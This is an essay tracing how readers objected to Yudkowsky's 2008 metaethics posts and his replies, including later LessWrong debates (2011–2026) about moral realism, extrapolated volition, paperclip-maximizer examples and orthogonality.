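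The third promise was to Roko. Yudkowsky asked him to restate his proposal without the word "correct", and told him not to worry if he couldn't, because "it's coming up". Roko said he looked forward to that. Thirty-three days later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky did this for the word "right". But Roko had asked about a machine that improves on human opinions, and knowing what "right" stands for isn't enough to write the code for one.

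*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, published on 10 August, is closer to Roko's proposal. Some of the creatures in the fable assume that a machine cleverer than themselves would build only correct heaps, but a human reader can see that its goals might have nothing to do with heaps. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is enough to make a machine moral. Roko, however, had wanted to begin by teaching the machine what people believe about ethics, so Yudkowsky kept this promise only in part.

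### The promises he made in July and August

In the text of *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky announced three more posts. They would cover whether we could be justified in forcing a psychopath to take a pill that made him more like other people, how to extrapolate someone's volition, and paperclip maximizers. He also wished he had already written a post on interpersonal morality.

*Interpersonal Morality* appeared less than seventeen hours later. In it, Yudkowsky admitted that he had forgotten to explain how morality applies to more than one person at a time. He returned to the person who insists on the whole pie, and added that the others should hold him off by force if he tried to take more than his share. He also explained that having a right to keep your wallet means that a third person should help you keep it and a fourth should approve of the help. He thought a right to be free from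 starvation made no sense under this definition, unless it meant that somebody would help you take another person's hamburger. A commenter objected that such a right makes perfect sense under the same definition, since it would mean that third parties should help the starving.

This didn't settle the question about the pill, because holding someone off is different from changing what he values. Yudkowsky returned to the pill in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, but only to ask whether a fully informed psychopath would choose to take it. He didn't say in either post whether anyone could rightly force it on a psychopath who refused.

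Yudkowsky gave his view of paperclip maximizers over several posts. In *Interpersonal Morality* he wrote that you can't have a moral conversation with some things, and that a paperclip maximizer has no intuition that a principle should hold for everyone. This explains why arguing with one is useless but not how to treat it. The reader who had asked about giving a weak maximizer a bale of wire wanted to know whether the two sides could negotiate or whether the stronger must win. In September, in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky at least considered a case in which people and a paperclip maximizer would both gain by cooperating.

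Yudkowsky did less to keep his promise about extrapolated volition. He had described the proposal in a 2004 document, which a commenter pointed out to the others, but the closest he came to explaining it that July was in a comment. Mike Blume had asked whether, after extrapolation, a father whose culture practises female genital cutting would spare his daughter, and whether a petty thief would decide that he shouldn't have Blume's iPod. Yudkowsky told him to imagine that the father knew both of his daughter's possible lives as though he had lived them, and that the thief had read everything in the Library of Congress, including everything ever written about morality.

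TGGP answered that women who have undergone the procedure commonly carry it out. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that these women must not know the true difference between the two lives. TGGP asked whether anyone had ever known it. The question is reasonable, because if nobody has had the knowledge the extrapolation requires, we can't check what people would conclude from it. In *Mirrors and Paintings*, from 23 August, Yudkowsky wrote about an AI that extrapolates the wishes of the pebble-sorting creatures, but he mostly set aside how the extrapolation would work.

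Yudkowsky also told Ord that rules such as "the end doesn't justify the means" make sense for humans because we overestimate how likely we are to achieve the end, especially when the means give us power. He said this deserved a separate post, and in October he wrote several, beginning with *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

At the end of his reply to Chappell, on 10 August, Yudkowsky said that "tomorrow" he would try to justify in more detail how there can be moral disagreement in a purely physical universe. The next post, which *Seq Rerun Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* dates to 12 August, went up about 25 hours after the promise. Yudkowsky had found that "computation" didn't convey what he meant, so he used "abstracted idealized dynamic" instead and explained it with calculators. If a calculator overheats and gives the wrong sum, we can still say which sum it was supposed to compute.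 This helps show how people can be wrong about their own morality, and so how two people with the same standard can disagree. But it doesn't explain disagreement in Chappell's case, where the standards differ.

### How he replied to each objection

The table lists the main objections and a few questions readers pressed. "Met" means the reply addressed the point as the reader put it, whether or not everyone was persuaded.

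| Objection or question | Thread or occasion (2008) | Form of reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument need only move rational minds | *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, 26 June | Another commenter | Met in part |
| The word "mind" is too broad (Vassar, Goetz) | Same thread | None found | Left open |
| An AI could work out who is correct (Roko) | Same thread | Comment, then later posts | Met in part |
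| The theory needs a short summary (Hanson) | *The Meaning of Right*, 29 July | Comment agreeing | Left open |
| Why this function and not another? (Wood, Allan and others) | Same thread | Section added to the post, comments, later posts | Met in part |
| Rightness doesn't add up backwards (Ord) | Same thread | Comment | Met in part |
| Everyone else must stop Yudkowsky's AI (Unknown) | Same thread | Comments by Yudkowsky and others | Met |
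| The function might as well be a stone tablet | Same thread | Another commenter | Met in part |
| The order of the arguments may matter (Marcello) | Same thread | Comment, probably a year or more later | Met in part |
| Should we give a weak paperclip maximizer some wire? | Same thread | None found | Left open |
| The theory leaves no room for disagreement (Chappell) | Quoted on 10 August | Full post | Met in part |
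| Which facts determine Bob's morality? (Chappell) | *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, 10 August | Comments to other readers | Met in part |
| We should value what nearly all agents find useful (Roko) | July and August | Full post, *Invisible Frameworks* | Met |

Yudkowsky answered readers in full posts when he regarded them as experts or when they kept pressing a point. He called Chappell "a pro", as he had called Ord in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Roko had no such standing, but he kept raising his idea of universal instrumental values. In the July thread, Roko wrote that Hollerith had independently reached a similar idea and called it "goal system zero". Yudkowsky finally took up Roko's version in *Invisible Frameworks* on 22 August.

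Other readers gave many of the answers. The commenter Unknown gave up his objection after people discussed compromise. He still thought everybody's computation was different, but now suspected that each included terms favouring compromise, which might lead them all to the same result. Someone called Nick replied to the commenter addressed as Richard, who had compared the function to a stone tablet. Nick said the tablet would contain only what Yudkowsky himself would conclude if he were perfectly informed and rational. Richard admitted that he had misunderstood some of the notation, but he didn't think this weakened his point.

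Marcello's question drew little response at first. Nick mentioned in passing that he shared the concern, but the discussion moved on. Yudkowsky answered Marcello after someone asked him directly, in a comment from the LessWrong years, whether he had thought about the problem. In his exchange with Allan, Yudkowsky asked a question, Allan answered it, and Yudkowsky didn't respond.

### Arguing with an unfinished theory

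Serial publication made it hard for readers to know when to object. If they objected at once, the next post might contain the answer, but if they waited, the discussion would have moved to another thread. Ord said he had concerns about the theory as a whole but expected more posts and more chances to raise them, so for the time being he criticised one part. Years later, a reader who listed his worries about *The Meaning of Right* apologised in case it was bad form to respond before reading the rest.

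The clearest case of an objection lost in this way is Hollerith's reply, which he spent more than twelve hours on and then withheld. He judged that nothing he had written added or clarified anything, and thought he might just explain his views on his own blog without trying to connect them to the discussion. He didn't leave immediately, and he came back to clarify one of his comments nine days after posting it. But we can't tell whether the long reply would have posed a problem for Yudkowsky's argument.

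Roko also put off some of his replies. He had promised Prase and IL a blog post, and he told Hollerith he owed him one too. Anyone who followed only the thread would have seen good objections that Roko didn't answer there, along with objections that Yudkowsky promised to answer later.

The format also helped Yudkowsky, because he learned from the comments which steps people hadn't followed and could write about those next. *Interpersonal Morality* and the change from "computation" to "dynamic" both came about this way. A commenter who knew the terminology of moral philosophy recommended this approach. He told Yudkowsky not to worry too much about explaining every prerequisite in advance, because readers could then say which parts they doubted and skim the explanations of the rest. But he suggested sketching the conclusion early, at least in the planned book.

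Yudkowsky still wouldn't summarise the theory before he had written it. He published on the blog partly so that he could leave material out of the book and put in a footnote "with a clean conscience". This may have been the best way for him to write, but readers had to work out for themselves where the argument was going. One reader, who had expected the theory to give easy answers to moral questions, said he felt cheated when *Interpersonal Morality* didn't supply any.

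Misunderstandings were also harder to diagnose because the theory was spread over dozens of posts, and a critic might have missed some of them. When Yudkowsky tried to work out how Chappell had misread him about Bob, he suspected that Chappell might not have read them all.

### The marks on Caledonian's comments

In the July thread, before he started deleting parts of Caledonian's comments, Yudkowsky labelled the passages he would have removed. He labelled all of one comment, and all of another except a paragraph about how mathematicians prove things about infinite sets. He said he was cutting passages instead of banning Caledonian because many readers seemed to want him to stay.

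Most of the labelled text is abuse. Caledonian said that Yudkowsky should have been a theologian and told him to take a hard look at his motives. But he also complained that the post contained no operational definitions, which tell you how to check whether a word applies. That is a real criticism, and Andy Wood had made it more politely when he asked how anyone could determine which values the function contains. The paragraph about infinite sets stayed, and two people explained in reply that Yudkowsky was denying that you could persuade every mind, not that you could prove things about all of them.

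A reader called Lara objected to the threatened deletion because she thought a blog about bias should be willing to examine its own leader's biases. Another commenter called the passage she was defending a near-pure insult and fully supported removing it. Later in the thread, a comment by Caledonian has two phrases labelled as misrepresentation, and it still makes sense with the labels in place. Readers could judge this kind of editing for themselves, which they couldn't do with a deletion. Yudkowsky was deciding which criticisms had content, and he was the person Caledonian was criticising.

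Another reader wondered whether Hanson might be posting as Caledonian so that he could attack his co-author without endangering their friendship. Somebody with access to the site's records, presumably Yudkowsky, replied that he knew Caledonian's IP address and that Caledonian wasn't Hanson.

### Whether silence shows who was right

In 2011, LessWrong readers argued about what it means when Yudkowsky stops replying. One had credited him with either giving an adequate counterargument to criticism or dropping the belief. Chappell said he hadn't noticed this so much. His example was the philosophical zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without consciousness. Yudkowsky considers the idea incoherent. Chappell said he had refuted the assumptions about language behind this view, and that Yudkowsky "just disappeared" from the discussion without retracting the view.

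Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had clearly thought Chappell was confused and decided to stop arguing, and that his silence wasn't evidence about who was correct. When someone asked which of Chappell's beliefs were supposed to be confused, the participant listed five places where he thought Chappell had talked past Yudkowsky. For instance, Chappell had said that we can talk about unicorns although no unicorn has ever affected us. The participant answered that the idea of a unicorn affects us, which is enough to explain why we use the word.

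The participant was nearly right about Yudkowsky's silence. Only one of the sixty comments under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* is recognisably his, so comments there normally went without a reply from him, whatever their quality. Suppose he answered one comment in ten when he had a good reply, and none when he didn't. If we began with even odds that he had a good reply, his silence would move them only to ten to nine in favour of his having none. His silence is stronger evidence when he has devoted a whole post to an objection and the objector has answered, as Chappell did in August 2008, though even then he may have been busy with the next day's post.

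The critics' silence is also hard to interpret. Some participants in the 2011 discussion worried that people so rarely called Yudkowsky's views plainly false, though another thought those views took "an absolute hammering". Someone who had read the old posts in order of publication noticed that the sharpest critics tended to leave after a while, and thought they had little reason to stay. Another participant sometimes posted links to LessWrong in a chat channel full of computer science and mathematics students. The students often criticized the posts harshly there, but saw no reason to register on the site and explain their objections.

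## How later readers judged the exchange

LessWrong readers kept asking one another what Yudkowsky's theory was. On 29 January 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, under the username lukeprog, posted *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?*, which asked the forum to explain it. He knew the academic vocabulary of metaethics, but complained that Yudkowsky's terms made sense only to someone who had read hundreds of posts. He wanted Yudkowsky to state his position on the standard questions, such as whether moral claims can be true and whether accepting one necessarily motivates you.

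Chappell's short reconstruction, in which a speaker's desires fix what "right" refers to, gave Muehlhauser what he wanted and let him say what bothered him. The complaint about moral disagreement bothered him less than the other two, that under the theory a person's fundamental values couldn't be mistaken and that desires seemed the wrong thing to fix the meaning of a moral word. He also suspected a trick, perhaps unintended, in the use of words like "right". They suggest a standard with authority over everyone, and readers might still assume there was one after the theory had given it up.

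Soon afterwards he repeated the worry in a post urging people to work on metaethics before anyone built a superintelligent machine, and reported that a philosopher at Oxford had independently raised it with him. He counted Yudkowsky's belief in a theory as significant evidence for it and didn't claim that this one was wrong, but he thought that many clever people should check it because so much might depend on it.

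The suspicion fairly describes how readers can be misled. In Yudkowsky's sense of the word, a paperclip maximizer that kills people does wrong. A reader may take this to mean that the maximizer has a reason to stop, which Yudkowsky never claimed. That reader will think the theory establishes more than it does, even though Yudkowsky was open about what he was leaving out.

LessWrong readers called the posts the metaethics sequence. Yudkowsky acknowledged "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence" but thought it was a failure of communication. When Muehlhauser hoped to see the problems solved in fifteen years, Yudkowsky answered that he had already more or less resolved them and written up the result, which only some people had understood. He thought fifteen years was too long to spend absorbing somebody else's solution. In his view, the main question left for his institute was how to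 extrapolate a volition from the mess of a human mind, which he called a moral question rather than a metaethical one.

Wei Dai disagreed that the rest was finished. He argued that if a typical person's morality turned out to be incoherent after extrapolation, Yudkowsky's "right" wouldn't refer to anything, and that the word ought to mean something even then.

### Yudkowsky's second explanation

Yudkowsky also answered Muehlhauser in the January thread. He said the closest thing to his view in academic philosophy was moral functionalism, which holds roughly that a moral word refers to whatever ordinary features of the world fit the role our moral beliefs give it. Moral claims can therefore be true. He added that people don't all refer to the same facts when they say "should", which creates "the illusion of disagreement". In 2008 he had mostly tried to explain how Bob and Sally might share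 a standard, but here he stated without qualification the consequence that Chappell found unacceptable.

Muehlhauser asked whether anything except Gary's preferences could justify saying that Gary should do something. Yudkowsky thought the question was malformed because when Gary asks what is right, he is asking something like which outcome will help people have more fun, not about his own brain. As proof, Yudkowsky said that Gary would refuse a pill that changed his preferences, since it wouldn't change what is right.

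A reader called wedrifid, who didn't necessarily reject the conclusion, pointed out that the pill doesn't prove it. If Gary is asking which outcome fits his current preferences, he will still refuse the pill, because with other preferences he would work towards other outcomes. Another reader proposed a harder test, in which Gary decides whether his parents should have given him the pill as a small child. Wedrifid replied that having a current preference means wanting certain things to happen whatever state one's brain is in at any time, so Gary would also want his parents to have withheld the pill.

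This is a good objection to an example that Yudkowsky had relied on since 2008. The pill example refutes the view that acts are right if they satisfy whatever desires a person ends up with. But it can't show whether "right" is about happiness and survival or about Gary's present wish for them, because we would expect him to refuse the pill either way.

Muehlhauser still hadn't had what he called his "Aha!" moment. He asked whether Yudkowsky accepted five claims. Yudkowsky accepted four of them, including that human values are complex and that a change of metaethics needn't change how anyone behaves. The fifth was that nothing is fundamentally moral. Yudkowsky considered the phrase "fundamentally moral" too confused to be false. He asked whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime or gets its primeness from a label that somebody could attach to a different heap. He thought a murder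 is awful in the same way that the heap is prime.

XiXiDu, a frequent commenter, tried *No License To Be Human* and said he was giving up the series until he had learned a lot more. He thought it was wrong to suggest that anyone could read the series, because in his view you had to be a prodigy or a postgraduate.

Komponisto largely shared Yudkowsky's view but disagreed with him about why critics called it relativism. Yudkowsky had attributed the charge to confusion between what "right" means and how it came to mean that. Komponisto said that he and other experienced readers could tell the two apart, and that he still didn't think the theory was objective enough for people who worry about relativism.

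Chappell argued at length with a commenter called lessdazed about whether the theory explains morality or replaces it. The commenter said that as a child he had learned that the tooth fairy was really his mother, and asked what Chappell made of that. Chappell replied that he had instead learned that there is no tooth fairy and that his mother had left the coins. He thought that saying morality exists "as a computation" was much the same as saying the tooth fairy exists as one's mother.

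His opponent didn't think any single feature was essential to the tooth fairy. If we discovered a tiny magical woman who collects teeth from under pillows but travels by termite, most of us would say the tooth fairy burrows instead of flying. We would keep the name because enough of the old description would still be true.

Both of them could be right about their own examples, so the question is how much of the ordinary idea of morality Yudkowsky keeps when he describes morality as a computation. On this account, murder is wrong and remains wrong when people change their minds about it, but not every agent has a reason to avoid it, whatever that agent cares about. Chappell thought that a reason binding on every agent was what people most want to assert when they call something wrong. Someone who has never thought about paperclip maximizers may not have a settled opinion about whether such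 a reason exists.

### Whether we should obey our brains

The harshest critic of 2012 was a self-described amoralist who had read a summary of about 7,000 words and skimmed many of the other posts. He thought the claim that all human brains contain the same hardwired function for settling moral questions was implausible speculation. Even if they did, he saw no reason to follow it. He thought he could consistently regard his moral feelings as "despicable holdovers from the evolutionary past" and override them as far as possible. He also thought Yudkowsky had claimed to answer Moore's open question but had failed to do so.

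One participant asked what he would override them with, his spleen? He answered that he would use another part of his brain.

The exchange is more funny than helpful, but it shows a mistake by the critic. Yudkowsky never told people to obey their brains, and he had rejected that principle in *No License To Be Human*. If some part of the critic's mind condemned his other feelings after full reflection, that verdict would count towards the critic's morality in Yudkowsky's sense. The critic had a stronger point when he asked what made the brain's computation special and said that Hanson had already asked the right question about it. Allan had raised the same point in 2008 and got no answer that a follower of another morality couldn't also give.

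Several people told the critic that he shouldn't criticise posts he hadn't read. He replied that Yudkowsky dismissed whole schools of philosophy, and asked whether Yudkowsky had read a book by each of the philosophers involved. He also said that people in a normal forum would supply the argument he had supposedly missed. His request seems reasonable, especially since the argument is spread over more than thirty posts.

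### Four explanations of what went wrong

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later series, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, but the impression that the 2008 posts had failed was still common in October 2013. This puzzled Chris Hallquist, who wrote in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* (2013) that the posts had made perfect sense to him. He suggested that he might be unusual because he had a background in academic philosophy and had read Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters first. His post drew more than two hundred comments, and the commenters disagreed even about what needed explaining.

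A commenter called Ishaan thought readers were confused because they couldn't see how Yudkowsky could believe both that moral questions have definite answers and that no argument persuades every mind. Ishaan's answer was that Yudkowsky defines "good" as roughly what humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse. Under that definition, a paperclip maximizer can agree that killing is immoral and still kill people, because it doesn't care about morality. Other people use "good" to mean whatever an agent thinks everyone should promote, so they say that the maximizer considers paperclips good. Ishaan concluded that the confusion was entirely about words and that moral philosophers should have a separate word for each sense.

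This makes the two claims compatible, and it probably helped many people. But another reader noticed that defining "good" as what humanity's extrapolated volition endorses seems to imply that different things would be good if people were different, which Yudkowsky denied. To avoid this, the definition has to refer to the volition people actually have now. About eight years later, a commenter called TAG objected that any definition is an odd foundation for such a theory. Yudkowsky dislikes arguments that rely on definitions, and people didn't already accept this one.

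Jack, another commenter, thought he understood the theory and was baffled that anyone called it moral realism. As he described it, an animal on Earth has preferences about how the world should be and how similar animals should act, and English-speaking members of the species call some of these preferences "morality". To him this sounded like subjectivism, the view that moral statements are about people's attitudes. He suspected that LessWrong readers avoided the word because they had spent too long arguing with religious believers and relativists.

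Hallquist answered that English speakers determine what "water" means, but sentences about water aren't about English speakers. Jack had expected this reply. He said that some mathematical function also picks out everything Hallquist finds funny, so by the same reasoning Hallquist's sense of humour would be objective.

Jack's point is stronger than it looks, because one of the theory's defenders had more or less accepted it. Rob Bensinger compared morality to his preference for vanilla ice cream. He can't choose to lose the preference, it has physical causes we could study, and no argument would give it to every possible mind. He thought most people already regard beauty this way, and he saw nothing confusing about treating ethics similarly. If "not arbitrary" means only this, then morality is not arbitrary on Yudkowsky's theory, but this would probably not satisfy someone who wanted to be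 told that cruelty is objectively wrong.

The third explanation was that Yudkowsky had defended the wrong thing. Komponisto distinguished two claims, which he wrote as equations using CEV (coherent extrapolated volition).

1. morality[humans] = CEV[humans]
2. for all X, morality[X] = CEV[X]

Komponisto read the first as a theory of ethics, because it is about where human beings should look for the right answer. He read the second as metaethical, because it explains what makes something the morality of any given group. He thought Yudkowsky had argued for the first, assumed the second without saying so, and then spent much of his effort denying claims that don't follow from the first, such as the claim that changing human values tomorrow would change what we mean by "morality" today. Komponisto would have preferred a series about the orthogonality thesis.

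Yudkowsky would presumably reject the second equation as written, because in his usage the Babyeaters have no morality. Even with different notation, he would still need a general account of why a creature's moral-sounding words refer to what they do. Komponisto was right that most of the posts argue about something else. One commenter replied that the purpose of metaethics is to point to an ethical theory. The two then argued about the definition of metaethics, and the commenter eventually concluded that it was best to say as little as possible.

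Muehlhauser made a related but more specific comment nearly three years after asking for help, writing, "I remain confused." He thought Yudkowsky had successfully argued that something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to say that it is true in our universe, which would require people's values to converge strongly once they had better information and time to resolve contradictions. Muehlhauser couldn't find an argument for this convergence, and the genetic argument for psychological unity doesn't establish it.

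The last explanation came from a reader called byrnema. In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky had asked readers, in effect, whether they would kill babies if that were inherently the right thing to do. He expected them to recoil, and so to discover that they didn't really want an external authority to settle what is right. But byrnema didn't recoil, reasoning that if killing babies were inherently right, then it would be right. Byrnema found such cases easy to imagine, for instance if the babies would otherwise suffer.

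Hallquist asked whether this was a coherent possibility or more like imagining that a statement and its denial are both true. Another participant thought that the word "inherently" was meant to exclude cases like the suffering babies, but couldn't work out how. A further difference matters more for the theory. Yudkowsky relied on the intuition that murder would still be wrong if we came to approve of it, but byrnema wrote that "my morality changes" when imagining different circumstances. Anyone who reacts like this will find the pill example unconvincing, however carefully they read it.

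A harsher commenter in the same thread called a fair bit of the series "a long, rambling and esoteric bunch of special pleading" from premises the commenter didn't share. Hallquist accepted "long and rambling" and asked which premises were meant, and byrnema answered that question.

### What the votes measure

LessWrong shows a score beside each comment, roughly the votes in favour minus the votes against. The scores do not necessarily show which side readers thought was right.

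| Comment | What it said | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chappell, 2011 | Reconstructs the theory, then objects to it | 63 |
| Ishaan, 2013 | The confusion is about words | 38 |
| Yudkowsky, 2011 | The theory resembles moral functionalism | 30 |
| Komponisto, 2011 | Chappell's summary is excellent, but no theory could be as objective as he wants | 26 |
| Muehlhauser, 2013 | Convergence of values needs an argument | 26 |
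| Jack, 2013 | The theory is subjectivism | 12 |
| Komponisto, 2013 | The posts defend an ethical theory | 6 |
| Chappell, 2011 | Komponisto's reply supports error theory equally well | −1 |

Chappell wrote both the highest-scoring comment and the lowest. The highest-scoring one contains a clear summary and three objections, and readers may have voted for it because they liked either part. The lowest-scoring one makes only the point about error theory. That point is sound, but more readers voted against the comment than for it.

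Scores also depend on how a comment is written. The amoralist of 2012 said that when he stated his criticisms neutrally, people sometimes upvoted them but treated them as minor, so he had started using insults to show that he meant them. Another participant replied that the voting buttons come at the end of a comment, which is where his insults tended to be. In a later argument about whether Yudkowsky's early posts are clear, someone opened one of the metaethics posts with 130 votes and one with 21, found both readable, and suggested that votes measure how useful people found a post.

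The comments are better evidence, at least about whether the disagreement was all a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky more or less accepted Chappell's restatement of the theory, and Chappell still rejected the theory. Komponisto accepted most of the theory but still called it relativism. These cases show that a reader could understand Yudkowsky and still disagree with him. We can't tell from them how many of the other critics had understood him, and people who gave up halfway through the series mostly left no comment.

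### From missing arguments to moral endpoints

Later attempts to explain the theory met the same objection Muehlhauser had raised. One LessWrong contributor tried to explain the whole series in plain language in a single post, using elves who care about Christmas spirit the way humans care about morality. A critic replied that the post gave no evidence that people would agree about morality if they knew more facts. We know more than our ancestors did and have changed our minds about some moral questions, but it doesn't follow that knowing more made us right.

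In a discussion of what values an AI should preserve, a defender of Yudkowsky's approach compared morality to chess, where two people can talk about the same rules while disagreeing about what they are. Another participant objected that he can look up a chess rule he is unsure about, but he could learn everything there is to know about fish and still be unsure whether he cares about their suffering. His reason was that there is more than one reasonable way to turn the facts about him into a set of preferences.

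A third participant, who had studied metaethics, asked what Yudkowsky's account of moral words was supposed to prove about realism. Some realists also think that "good", like "healthy", has to be judged relative to a kind of creature. They think we can discover what is good for human beings by investigation, as we discover what is healthy, and that our preferences don't necessarily settle the question. Few of the people who argued about the realist label in 2013 had considered this view.

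More recently, a commenter who was apparently Wei Dai wrote that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics. He thought it was a bad plan to solve such problems under a deadline and build the answer into an AI, particularly when most professional philosophers think the answer is wrong. His objection is close to Ord's 2010 complaint but adds a practical conclusion. Someone replied by asking whether a person couldn't reason their way to the correct theory before the whole field was convinced. They could, but they would have to be very sure of it before acting for everyone else, and Yudkowsky's own proposal was meant to protect people from that kind of confidence.

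The LessWrong post *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* (2026) still uses the June argument as a premise. It defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by that position's own standards. Reality rules out some candidates, since people tend to abandon policies that don't work. But the post doubts that there is only one endpoint, because of a suspicion that "there are no universally compelling arguments". Possible endpoints include a universe full of flourishing life and an empty universe, which somebody might prefer if they cared only about preventing suffering.

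The example supports this conclusion better than the premise does. A mind with a trapdoor is enough to establish the premise, but an endpoint has to survive its own reflection, so the relevant minds are roughly the rational ones that the first objectors wanted to discuss in 2008. The premise doesn't show that such minds would keep disagreeing, but the two attitudes to suffering provide a plausible reason to think they would. The post doesn't address Chappell's question of whether an endpoint could satisfy its own standards and still be mistaken.

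A second post from 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, begins by conceding the June argument that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts from no assumptions. It argues instead that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world better will tend to outlast the others. If this process has an endpoint, the post argues, it is "intelligence optimization itself" rather than human morality or paperclips.

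The post combines Goetz's point about competition with Roko's idea of universal instrumental values, in a way that avoids Yudkowsky's answer to Roko. The wide usefulness of a means may be no reason to adopt it as an end, but natural selection could still fill the world with agents that value intelligence for its own sake, if they outcompete agents that merely use it. However, a capable paperclip maximizer would also try to become more intelligent. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't identify the values that deserve to win, which Roko was looking for.

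A LessWrong reader who had thought a great deal about orthogonality couldn't tell whom a recent essay against it was arguing with. The essay attacked the idea that a machine able to reflect and improve itself would stay bound to some thin goal it had picked up in training. The reader asked, "Who says this?" The first commenters had similarly asked Yudkowsky who believed in universally compelling arguments.
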